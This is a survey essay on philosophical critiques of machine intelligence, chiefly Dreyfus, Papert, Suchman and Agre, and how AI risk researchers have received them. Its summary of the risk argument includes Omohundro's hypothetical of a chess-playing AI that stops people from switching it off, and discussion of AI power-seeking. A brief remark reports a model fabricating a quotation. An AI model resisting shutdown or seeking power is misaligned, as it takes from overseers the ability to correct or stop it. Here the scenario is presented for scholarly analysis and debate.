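# Philosophical critics of machine intelligence and how AI risk thinking has received them

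## What the critics claim and what the AI risk argument needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the project of building machines that can do what people use their intelligence for, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or running a business. Since the 1960s a number of philosophers, joined by some dissidents inside the field, have argued that the project must fail, or must fail if researchers go about it in the usual way. Others worry that it may succeed so well that the machines endanger humanity. The two groups should engage with each other's arguments, because the danger depends on whether such machines can be built.

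### Two ways of building an intelligent machine

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers worked in a style now called symbolic AI. The programmer writes down facts and rules in explicit symbols, and the program reasons by applying the rules to the facts. A symbolic program for medical diagnosis might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", which somebody had to think of and type in. A learning system instead contains many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure uses data to adjust them until the output is close to what the trainers want. Nobody writes the rules, and often nobody can say afterwards what they are. The language models behind today's chatbots are learning systems.

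In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass as human in typed conversation. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write all of that by hand. It seemed better to him to write a simple "child machine" and teach it, partly through rewards and punishments, though he warned that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The statistician I. J. Good took a similar view in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

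### Three families of critique

According to the situated cognition view, most intelligent action arises from continuous interaction with a particular setting, and a plan is at most a rough aid. Someone cooking dinner in a friend's kitchen, for example, starts without a complete plan, opens drawers to find a knife, tastes the sauce, and turns down the heat when the pan smokes. A program that describes the world, computes a plan and then carries it out will go wrong as soon as the kitchen differs from the description. Much of Hubert Dreyfus's attack on rule-based AI is an argument of this kind.

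The embodiment thesis is that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts. When someone lifts an empty suitcase they believe is full, their arm flies up because it was ready for a weight they never put into words. Defenders of the thesis think much of human knowledge is like this, and that it grounds words such as "heavy" (links them to things in the world). The thesis is often paired with situated cognition, but a factory arm repeating one fixed motion has a body and hardly responds to its situation. Turing was not worried about "the legs, eyes, etc.", because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had been educated through her remaining senses. He still thought it worth trying to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things.

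Impossibility arguments are more sweeping. If you ask a friend, "Will you answer no to this question?", neither yes nor no can be a truthful answer. Mathematical logic can produce a related question for any given computer, one that it must get wrong or never answer. Some philosophers conclude that human minds are not computers, because they can see the problem with the question. Other impossibility arguments start from different mathematics or apply only to machines built by one particular method.

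### The AI risk argument

The argument for catastrophic risk comes in many versions. Its core fits in four lines:

1. Machines can match and then exceed human ability at tasks that bring power in the world, perhaps quickly.
2. Great ability does not guarantee good goals.
3. Many different goals give an agent reason to gain power.
4. So machines of this kind could be catastrophic for humanity.

The word "quickly" points to the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The idea goes back to Good, who argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at all such tasks would also design better machines than people do, and its successors would do better still. The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out an assumption behind this, that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity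 to design intelligent systems, or C(t) = a × I(t), where I is the intelligence available at time t, C is the design capacity and a is a positive constant. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the risk arguments, point out that the equation makes sense only if amounts of intelligence can be multiplied. If people can only rank them, like finishing places in a race, no system is "twice as intelligent" as another. Some AI researchers, including François Chollet, deny that an explosion will happen. The risk argument does not need one, though, because software is easy to copy and a very large population of roughly human-level systems might gain power by numbers alone.

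Premise 2 rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its best-known examples, such as a brilliant machine that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is narrower than what many critics mean by the word. The thesis concerns only what is logically possible, not which goals real systems are likely to have. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that a machine would need a richer intelligence to be dangerous, one that includes reflecting on its own goals, and that such a machine would not keep just any goal. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such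 reflection. This is a fair reply to the claim that reflection always improves goals, but it leaves open how often it does.

Premise 3, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described these as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that a capable enough robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off.

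Power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of money, which would help Thorstad with many goals. Thorstad still would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too. The risk argument needs the much stronger claim that many artificial agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad finds no good argument for that claim. This finding is about missing support, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes, and does not show that such agents would be harmless.

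### Where the critiques land

All three families mainly attack premise 1, the one about ability. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity might survive the arrival of AI. They cite Dreyfus under "technical plateau", the story in which the science proves too hard. Thorstad likewise places Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, among those who doubt that anyone can build powerful enough systems.

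An impossibility argument that holds for every computer may stop the risk argument at its first step, while one that holds for a single method only postpones the risk until somebody finds another. Cappelen and colleagues say that doubts about scaling up language models may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. Showing that one method fails doesn't undercut the premises about goals and power either, because Omohundro meant them to apply equally to neural networks, theorem provers and any other design.

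There is also the question of how much ability the argument requires. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the usual scenario as one that assumes general AI at the human level or above. But Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set the bar lower. The systems in that report need only beat the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They must also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. A proof that no machine can have the whole of human intelligence could leave that version standing. (Carlsmith first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.)

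Situated cognition critics also reject the picture of intelligence in Carlsmith's argument, in which dangerous systems act by planning from models of the world. If capable machines turn out to work some other way, the step from goals to power-seeking needs a new defence. The usual reply is that pursuing goals is so useful that designers will build machines to do it, or that training will produce machines that do it even if nobody intends this. Bales and colleagues regard the matter as open.

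A defender of embodiment can also challenge premise 3 by arguing that a thing with no living body has no needs and so no urge to survive. But Bostrom's argument does not rely on such an urge. An agent with a future goal has a reason to keep existing so that it can pursue that goal, and a program that can copy itself need not depend on any particular machine. A cruder objection is that a machine without a body cannot hurt anybody, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this objection its own heading, "AI Has No Body". Showing that software can do harm through people and networks answers the cruder objection, but it does not settle whether a machine without a body could become intelligent enough to attempt such harm.

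### "Cannot do it" and "does not really think"

Some critics say that a machine will never be able to do certain things, while others grant that it might do them but deny that it would be thinking. Both claims appear among the nine objections Turing listed in 1950 when defending the "imitation game", a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation.

| Objection | What the objector holds | Kind of claim | Turing's reply |
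|---|---|---|---|
| Theological | Thinking belongs to the immortal soul | Does not really think | God could give a machine a soul |
| Heads in the sand | Thinking machines would be too dreadful | Neither; a wish | Consolation suits it better than refutation |
| Mathematical | Some questions defeat any given machine | Cannot do it | Nobody has proved that people are free of such limits |
| Consciousness | A machine might write a sonnet but would feel nothing | Does not really think | The same doubt applies to other people |
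| Various disabilities | A machine will never fall in love, learn or enjoy strawberries | Cannot do it | People generalise from the crude machines they have seen |
| Lady Lovelace's | A machine does only what we order it to do | Cannot do it | Machines often surprise their makers, and could learn |
| Continuity | Nerves vary smoothly, digital computers in steps | Cannot do it | The interrogator could not exploit the difference |
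| Informality | No rulebook covers all human conduct | Cannot do it | Human behaviour may still follow natural laws |
| Extrasensory perception | A telepath would beat the machine | Cannot do it | Use a "telepathy-proof room" |

Some of Turing's replies are stronger than others, and he may not have aimed at rigour. Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, quotes Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, who called the paper "propaganda" more than a contribution to philosophy.

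Only the "cannot do it" claim obviously threatens the risk argument. Bales and colleagues state that the argument does not assume machines will be conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires; it is enough that they are very good at tasks useful for gaining power. John Searle's Chinese Room, the best-known later argument that machines do not really think, can therefore be sound without reducing the risk. But risk researchers can use this reply too freely. A critic may hold that a machine without understanding will also fail in unfamiliar situations. That is a prediction about ability and should be judged by evidence about ability.

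### The two communities and the four outcomes

The AI research community consists of the people in universities and companies who build and study AI systems. The AI risk community consists of the researchers, institutes, funders, lab safety teams and forums concerned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Thorstad's list of organisations working on the problem includes nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, government institutes, grantmakers, university centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which also build the most advanced systems. Online forums matter too. After Müller and Cannon published their objection in a philosophy journal, one of them posted it to LessWrong, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, to ask what they had missed.

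Many of the people who warn about AI risk are AI researchers, and this has long been true. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent in the field, have warned of existential risk from AI. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, traces such warnings by computer scientists back to Turing in 1951 and Norbert Wiener in 1960. Risk researchers could therefore learn of a critique directly or from colleagues who had encountered it years earlier while building systems.

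Four words describe what researchers did with a critique. They *adopted* it if they changed what they built or studied and credited the critic. They *converted* it if they turned the critic's difficulty into a technical problem and rejected the conclusion, as when a critic says that no program can tell which facts matter and an engineer tries to write one that can. They *set it aside* if they answered it, or called it irrelevant, and carried on as before. They *ignored* it if a search of the relevant literature finds no substantial reply, though the search may have missed one.

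Influence is hard to prove because a field can reach a critic's conclusion independently. In 1950, fifteen years before Dreyfus's first report on AI, Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality and proposed machines that learn. The later move from rules to learning therefore does not by itself show that Dreyfus caused it. Better evidence would be a dated change of direction and a statement from the researchers who made it about what prompted them. Bostrom provides that kind of evidence in a footnote crediting Omohundro's "pioneering papers" on instrumental convergence. Bales and colleagues remark that machine learning has moved beyond many of the approaches Dreyfus criticised, but this would be true even if nobody in machine learning had read him.

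## Hubert Dreyfus and the critique of rule-based AI

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who specialised in Martin Heidegger and other European thinkers, which made him an unlikely person to assess a computing project. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate its new AI programme (Brey, 2001). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, ran the programme.

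Dreyfus's scathing evaluation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists, who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He developed the argument in a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He attacked the idea that a digital computer could become intelligent by applying explicit rules to explicit data. He did not rule out intelligent machines altogether, since he accepted that the brain is a physical device and that somebody might one day build another like it.

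### Where the programs stalled

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. When Dreyfus reviewed the field's progress eight years later, a chess program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mostly learned how complicated grammar and meaning are. Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stalled. He remarked that the researchers' definition of progress would also count the first man to climb a tree as making progress toward reaching the moon.

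Most engineering projects stall at some point, so the pattern alone proves little, but Dreyfus's explanation of it is more interesting. Newell and Simon had recorded people thinking aloud while they solved problems, and Dreyfus compared these records with what the programs did. One chess player began by remarking that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Programs could also work through moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out", but the player had apparently "zeroed in" on the rook without checking the board piece by piece. Dreyfus thought a faint awareness of the rest of the board had guided the player, like the awareness people have of a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops.

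The logic programs had a related gap. Newell, Shaw and Simon devised one that planned with only the eight "essential" operations of logic and left the other four for later. They had decided which operations were essential themselves, before the program ran, and Dreyfus objected that this decision was the part that took insight.

### A sentence that no list of rules settles

Dreyfus took his main example about translation from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation and concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. In the example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The sentence to be translated is "The box was in the pen." Anyone with decent English knows that this pen is a playpen. A program translating the sentence into French has to choose between the two meanings, because French has different words for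 a playpen and a writing pen.

A programmer could try to write the rule. Toy boxes are bigger than writing pens, so the program could store typical sizes and reject any reading in which the contents are bigger than the container. That works for the sentence about John but not for "The ink was in the pen", since ink fits in either kind of pen. The programmer could add a rule that ink goes with writing pens, but it would fail in a story where a toddler runs off with a bottle of ink and the parents find both in the playpen. An exception for stories about toddlers would fail when a toddler watches someone refill a fountain pen. Even the rule about sizes would fail in a spy story where a tiny box is hidden in a hollow pen. To decide whether a rule applies, the program needs the same understanding of the story that the rules were meant to replace.

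Dreyfus drew two separate points from Bar-Hillel's example. The first is that people know so many facts that nobody, human or machine, could search a list of them for every sentence. The second, which would hold even if the list were short, is that a program needs strict rules for using its clues, and people do not use words by strict rules. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd and "stand one mile away" to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Listeners make the meaning as precise as the occasion requires and leave the rest vague, an ability Dreyfus called ambiguity tolerance.

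### The problem of deciding what is relevant

The toy box example illustrates the relevance problem, the general difficulty a system has in finding the facts that matter in a situation without first examining all the facts that don't.

Dreyfus used the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and once in a while something like that decides the race. A program that tries to examine every such possibility will never finish. Thirty yes-or-no factors already give 2^30 combinations, about a billion. If the program uses a fixed list of factors instead, it will sometimes miss what an alert person would have caught.

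A program that is given rules about which facts are relevant must also work out which of those rules suit the present case, and for that it needs further rules. Dreyfus found this regress in a plan to have a problem-solving program improve its own methods. He thought people avoid the regress because they have needs. On his account, they feel that something is unsatisfactory before they can say what it is, and this makes some parts of the situation stand out.

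AI researchers usually discuss the problem of relevance as the "frame problem", a term that at first meant something narrower. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic. If a robot paints a block red, the block's colour changes, but logic alone does not guarantee that the block is still on the table or that the door is still shut, so the programmer has to state that painting changes neither. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts that might change, this could take nearly 100,000 extra statements. Logicians later found compact ways of saying "and nothing else changes", which largely solved the narrow problem. But someone still has to decide which facts and effects to include in the description, which was the problem that concerned Dreyfus.

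Dreyfus's own answer was that people rely on background know-how, a practical skill they never learned as a set of facts. *Building Heideggerian AI*, a recent essay in the online publication Components, retells his example of giving presents. He argued that knowing what a gift is can't be separated from knowing how to give one at the right time and in the right way. Cash is a normal wedding present in some countries but would insult the host at a dinner party. A list of facts about gifts would need another list of when each fact applies, and the regress would start again.

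### Four assumptions

*What Computers Can't Do* traced the researchers' optimism to four assumptions. Early versions of all of them are in the 1965 report.

The **biological assumption** is that the brain, at some level, works in on-off steps like a digital computer. Dreyfus cited research suggesting that the junctions between nerve cells add up incoming signals in a graded way, more like an analogue device.

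The **psychological assumption** is that the mind works by applying rules to bits of information, whether or not the person notices. When a program's record contained steps that a human solver had not mentioned, Newell and Simon supposed that the person had performed them unconsciously. This is a reasonable working hypothesis, but Dreyfus objected that they then cited the programs as evidence for it, even though one of their own comparisons had left five discrepancies between program and person.

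The **epistemological assumption** is that formal rules can describe people's intelligent behaviour, however people produce it, and that a computer can follow those rules to reproduce it. This is the assumption an engineer needs, because the rules could work even if people don't follow them, just as astronomers can calculate where a planet will be although planets do not solve equations. In 1965 Dreyfus considered a strong version, which holds that a computer can in principle simulate a brain because the brain obeys physics and computers can solve the equations of physics. He granted this but replied that nobody knew the equations, that solving them would take far too long, and that such a program would be calculating chemistry, which was not what Newell and Simon meant by processing information.

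The **ontological assumption** is that the world consists of separate facts that each make sense on their own, so a programmer can enter them into a machine one at a time. Dreyfus thought facts get their meaning from the situation. For example, whether a chess piece is "in danger" depends on who is attacking and who has time to respond, and to judge those things a player must already know which pieces are in danger.

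A researcher can drop the biological and psychological assumptions and give up only a theory about people. The epistemological and ontological assumptions matter more to anyone who wants to build an intelligent machine.

### Papert's reply and the chess game

Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's report, according to Brey. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, drafted a reply several chapters long, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of knowing almost nothing about programming and of taking his own failure to imagine a method as proof that none existed. Papert preferred the reasoning of his "maiden Aunt Agatha", who doubted that machines could be like her because they don't love or make jokes.

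Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the present, not making a prediction.

He was right about the sentence. But the same report listed chess among the activities in which significant progress would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, and Mac Hack ran on an ordinary one. Papert turned this into a dilemma. If Mac Hack was significant progress, then Dreyfus's way of judging the limits was unreliable. If it wasn't, because it was no world champion and did not think like a person, then the limits might lie beyond ordinary human ability, and researchers who aimed only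 for ordinary ability were not deluded. Dreyfus has no good answer to this on chess. But the game had no bearing on his claims about everyday language or on whether people find good moves by searching.

Several of Papert's technical points were also good. Dreyfus had argued that a computer would get stuck in a loop if each word's meaning depended on the context and the context depended on the words. Papert answered with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but the equations are easy to solve, giving x = 100 and y = 1. Dreyfus had also said that a machine would not be subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the marks at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. Papert reported that some existing programs erred in the same direction as people.

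Papert was less successful on relevance. He pointed out that programs need not search a list from top to bottom, any more than people read the whole telephone directory to find one number. But a directory helps only someone who knows whose number they want, and the bettor does not know to look up goldenrod. Papert's example of a program that coped with ambiguity has a similar weakness. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems written in English, such as puzzles about how old Jane and Mary are, by treating every story as a description of an equation. Bobrow had therefore settled in advance what was relevant. Papert conceded that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that process speech, images or text, but he denied that Dreyfus had explained it.

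Dreyfus and Papert were also careless with other people's words. Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's praise of chess programs but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener warned that the programs would "commit absurdities". Papert wrote that Dreyfus never considered the size of computers, but Dreyfus had said that only experiment could show how much progress faster machines would bring.

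### What Dreyfus predicted

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four kinds and said what he expected of digital computers in each.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Forecast in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word dictionaries | Success | Success |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, draughts, reading typed pages | Success | Success |
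| Complex formal | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Little progress without human help | Programs beat the best human players at chess and go |
| Non-formal | Translating ordinary language, solving riddles, recognising distorted patterns | No workable program | Hand-written rules did poorly for decades; learned systems now do well |

The third row is wrong. Chess programs overtook the best players mainly by counting out, the method he thought would reach a limit. Dreyfus understood good play better than he understood what a digital computer could be made to do, and later game programs look more like his description of a human player. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of lecture slides on the 1965 report, Wollowski (2024) notes that the go program AlphaGo Zero uses learned pattern recognition to evaluate positions. It combines this with search, much as Dreyfus's chess player zeroed in and then counted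 out.

Dreyfus's worst mistake may have been about learning. He agreed with Bar-Hillel that a computer could translate well only if it learned about the world. But he thought that learning a language already requires fringe awareness, a sense of what is essential and tolerance for ambiguity, so researchers could not use learning to avoid the need for these abilities. He advised them to work on cooperation between people and computers in the short run, and to look to non-digital machines in the long run. He wrote that nothing could be done to build intelligent machines directly. Researchers who took this advice in 1965 would have given up on learning, the approach that eventually worked.

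### The rereading by AI risk researchers

Half a century later, people worried about AI risk returned to Dreyfus to work out whose AI forecasts to trust. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases: the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name; Dreyfus's report; Searle's Chinese Room; the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts; and Omohundro's paper on AI drives.

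For each one, they turned its claims into falsifiable statements, looked for hidden assumptions, and asked how believable it would have seemed to someone who did not know the outcome. For forecasts based on a trend, they also asked whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test, while Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which is supposed to cover everything from biological evolution to computing, does badly.

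Armstrong and colleagues had reasons to distrust experts before examining individual cases. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and people who forecast the arrival of human-level AI get almost none. In a collection of 95 dated forecasts, experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did (the standard deviations were 26 and 27 years). More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Kurzweil was a decent forecaster but overrated his own record. Volunteers rated his predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true 42% of the time, while a review he had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108.

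The Dartmouth organisers included McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They had built things, and they broke the problem into sensible parts. They expected that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Dreyfus, by contrast, was an outsider who insulted the field. Anyone judging by credentials would have backed the organisers, but their forecast was badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues judged that Dreyfus was right about ambiguity, context and unconscious processing, mostly for the right reasons, but overconfident in his conclusions. They concluded that experts are overconfident, that explicit models tend to beat personal judgement, and that the researchers of 1965 should at least have allowed that Dreyfus might have a point. They did not conclude that people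 should trust outsiders, who are usually wrong about AI.

Their verdict on Dreyfus is too kind in places. They credit him with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, but he lost to one within two years. They also describe him as very knowledgeable about current work, but Papert had pointed out that most of his examples came from a 1963 anthology of early papers. Their sample is also small and odd, since it consists of five predictions chosen because they were famous.

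Muehlhauser, who was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on AI risk, did not expect much from Dreyfus's report, the work of a continental philosopher with a dissertation on Heidegger. But in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser found its critique of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and complained that AI researchers had hardly answered it and had often misrepresented it when they did. Muehlhauser guessed that someone who spent forty hours on the state of the field in the late 1960s would probably have ended up a sceptic, while someone who spent fifteen hours, mostly talking to optimists, might well have believed them. These are impressions, as Muehlhauser says, and hindsight may have coloured them.

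Muehlhauser's favourable reading depends on taking Dreyfus's claims about what is impossible for a "digital computer" to mean a digital computer programmed by the methods of symbolic AI. This has some support, since Dreyfus granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain. But he also called for "non-digital automata", and in another paper, which Papert quotes, he said outright that the digital computer was the kind of machine that could not behave intelligently. His arguments are about hand-written rules, so they do not support his conclusion about digital computers in general.

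### Is a constant sceptic worth listening to?

One objection to the 2014 case study, raised in a forum discussion of it, was that Dreyfus always predicted failure, and a forecaster who always gives the same answer has nothing to teach. Someone in a desert town who predicts no rain every morning will have an excellent record, but a real forecaster has to do better than that baseline.

The table above is a partial answer, because Dreyfus did not always predict failure. He expected computers to succeed at some tasks and fail at others, and gave reasons for the difference. But his forecasts are hard to distinguish from the tougher baseline of predicting that whatever works now will keep working and whatever doesn't work now never will. Programs could already play draughts in 1965, and he expected success there. They could not play good chess or translate well, and he expected little or no success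 at either.

How good Dreyfus's predictions look also depends on when one judges them. His pessimism about machine translation looked excellent in 1975 and looks poor today. Predicting that a technology will never succeed is risky, but his criticism would have helped someone deciding in 1965 whether to fund another five years of translation research. It would have been much less useful for deciding whether to worry about machine intelligence in the following century.

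### Do learned systems prove him right?

By 1988 neural networks, learning systems made of many simple connected units, were popular again. In an essay that year, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described AI as a contest between two old schools. One modeled intelligence as problem solving and used logic, while the other modeled it as learning and used statistics. The brothers preferred the second school. In a passage that Components quotes, Hubert Dreyfus wrote that networks seem to undermine the belief that a system needs a theory of a subject to act intelligently in it.

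But the brothers were not confident that networks would succeed. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and they suspected that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared a good deal with people, perhaps including the layout of the brain and the needs of a human body.

In a 2007 paper, Dreyfus made a similar complaint about "Heideggerian AI", the work of researchers such as Philip Agre and David Chapman who had tried to build systems in the spirit of Heidegger, Dreyfus's favourite philosopher. He said their systems responded to features of the world that the designers had chosen beforehand, but could not discover that something new mattered. He thought a real solution would need a detailed model of a being with a body and needs like ours, and he doubted that anyone could produce one.

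Today's language models are an awkward test for Dreyfus. They have no needs and no human body, and they run on digital computers, yet they have no trouble with the toy box in the pen. They manage this without having been given a rule about the sizes of boxes. Wollowski finds that neural networks now outperform people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation. The exception is problem solving, and it has become harder to defend since 2024. Components goes further and says that the success of deep learning (the use of large neural networks) has shown the rationalist picture of the mind to be false.

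A trained network is a formal procedure. It does arithmetic in definite steps, and a person could in principle carry out every step on paper. The epistemological assumption that Dreyfus criticized can mean that people are able to write down the rules behind intelligent behaviour, or it can mean that some set of rules reproduces the behaviour, whether or not anyone can write it down. Learned systems are strong evidence that the assumption is false in the first sense and true in the second.

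In 1968 Papert illustrated how a machine can follow a program even when observers can't state its rule. He imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two piles while observers try to work out how it decides. They find rough descriptions of its method but never the exact criterion, and one of them concludes that no program could simulate a computer. Papert was mocking Dreyfus, who had inferred from the lack of a neat rule for recognising faces or playing games that no program could do it. Researchers studying a large neural network are in much the same position as those observers.

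A better defence of Dreyfus's claim about bodies and needs is that people with bodies and needs wrote the text that language models learn from, and their judgements about what matters run all through it. A model may get its sense of relevance from those judgements and be unable to acquire one by itself. If so, it should do worse where human writing offers little guidance, which researchers can test. In a small example of uneven behaviour, staff at Components asked several models for a quotation from the tennis player Roger Federer about pen holders. Some replied that they knew of none, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, usually made one up. But a made-up quotation is weak evidence about bodies, because the models differed a lot on this question even though none of them had a body.

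### Did anyone change course because of him?

Components credits Dreyfus with helping to build the philosophical foundations of deep learning, but names nobody who started training networks after reading him. The timing does not fit well either. In 1969, four years after his report, Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for such networks soon almost disappeared. According to the histories that Muehlhauser surveyed, researchers lost their early confidence in the 1970s because their own programs failed outside carefully simplified problems. Many of them then turned to expert systems, which apply a specialist's hand-written rules in a narrow field. Twenty years after Dreyfus attacked such rules, companies were buying more of them than ever, and by 1986 one expert system was saving the computer company DEC an estimated $40 million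 a year.

Most of the field set Dreyfus's critique aside, but some researchers rebuilt their work around Heidegger's ideas and credited Dreyfus. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Armstrong and colleagues quote, thought the field might have acted much earlier on some of Dreyfus's points if he had made them less aggressively.

Dreyfus's tone can't have helped, but it also mattered who was making the criticism. Dreyfus records that Harvard's Computation Laboratory dropped its work on translating Russian after Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, came to doubt that good automatic translation was possible. In 1966 an official advisory committee reported that no useful machine translation of scientific text was in sight, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Much of the pessimism about translation in Dreyfus's report came from Oettinger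 and Bar-Hillel, who had become pessimistic while working on the problem.

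## Situated action: Suchman, Winograd, Agre and Chapman

Some of Dreyfus's influence on AI came through the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied how people cope with office machines at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Dreyfus sat on her thesis committee at Berkeley, and her dissertation became the book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She introduced two graduate students at MIT's AI laboratory, Philip Agre and David Chapman, to the close study of everyday activity. Unlike Dreyfus, they could build AI systems, and they wrote a program based on what they learned.

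### The planning model

In the AI of the time, "planning" meant searching for a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal. Suppose a robot's goal is to have a mug of coffee on the desk. The planner has a model of the building and a list of possible actions, with the conditions each action requires and the changes it causes. It searches for a sequence that leads from the present state to the goal: go to the kitchen, grasp the mug, go to the desk, put the mug down. It stores this sequence, and a much simpler program, the executive, carries out the steps in order.

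The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had proposed the idea in 1960 as a theory of human behavior. They held that plans guide nearly everything people do. *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), Agre's doctoral thesis, quotes their claim that a plan is "essentially the same as a program for a computer".

*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes the problems with having a robot make a plan and then carry it out. Chapman had proved that the planner's task quickly becomes harder as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. The world also changes while the robot is working. A closed door can block a plan to fetch a pen from the kitchen. A pen on a desk just outside the kitchen makes the trip unnecessary, but an executive that checks only the conditions in its plan will miss it. A plan that mentions "mug A" is also useless until something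 works out which mug on the shelf is mug A.

### Suchman and the photocopier

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, the research report behind the book, begins with two navigators. The European charts a course and tries to stay on it. The Trukese navigator, from the western Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. At any moment he can point to where he is going, but he can't describe his course. Suchman claims that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese voyage. Plans, she wrote, "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". In her account, people leave their plans vague because they can't foresee the details, and afterwards they describe what they did as if they had followed the plan.

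Suchman tested this on a large copier with a computerised "expert help system". The system had a plan for each kind of copying job and showed users instructions on a screen. It tracked their place in the plan only through a few signals, such as button presses. She filmed pairs of beginners using the copier together, so that they would explain to each other what they thought was happening. In her transcripts she separated the actions the machine could detect from everything else the pair said and did.

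Some users saw a problem where there was none. To copy a book they had to place one page after another on the glass, so the same instruction kept coming back. The designers meant "now do the next page", but when a person repeats an instruction it often means that the listener got it wrong. Other users made a real mistake that went unnoticed. If they had asked for the wrong kind of job, their next actions could still fit the plan for that job, and the screen led them on as if all were well. A person standing next to them would have heard the puzzled conversation and stepped in. (The users weren't stupid. An earlier film that Suchman made at PARC shows the AI pioneer Allen Newell struggling with a copier.)

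Better sensors would have prevented some of this trouble, and a study of one machine cannot show that no machine could do better. But Suchman thought the difficulty went deeper, because what an instruction means depends on circumstances its writer cannot list in advance. Suchman called this "an intractable problem" for projects that try to settle the meaning beforehand. Bar-Hillel had found much the same difficulty in the word "pen".

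### How Pengi plays without a plan

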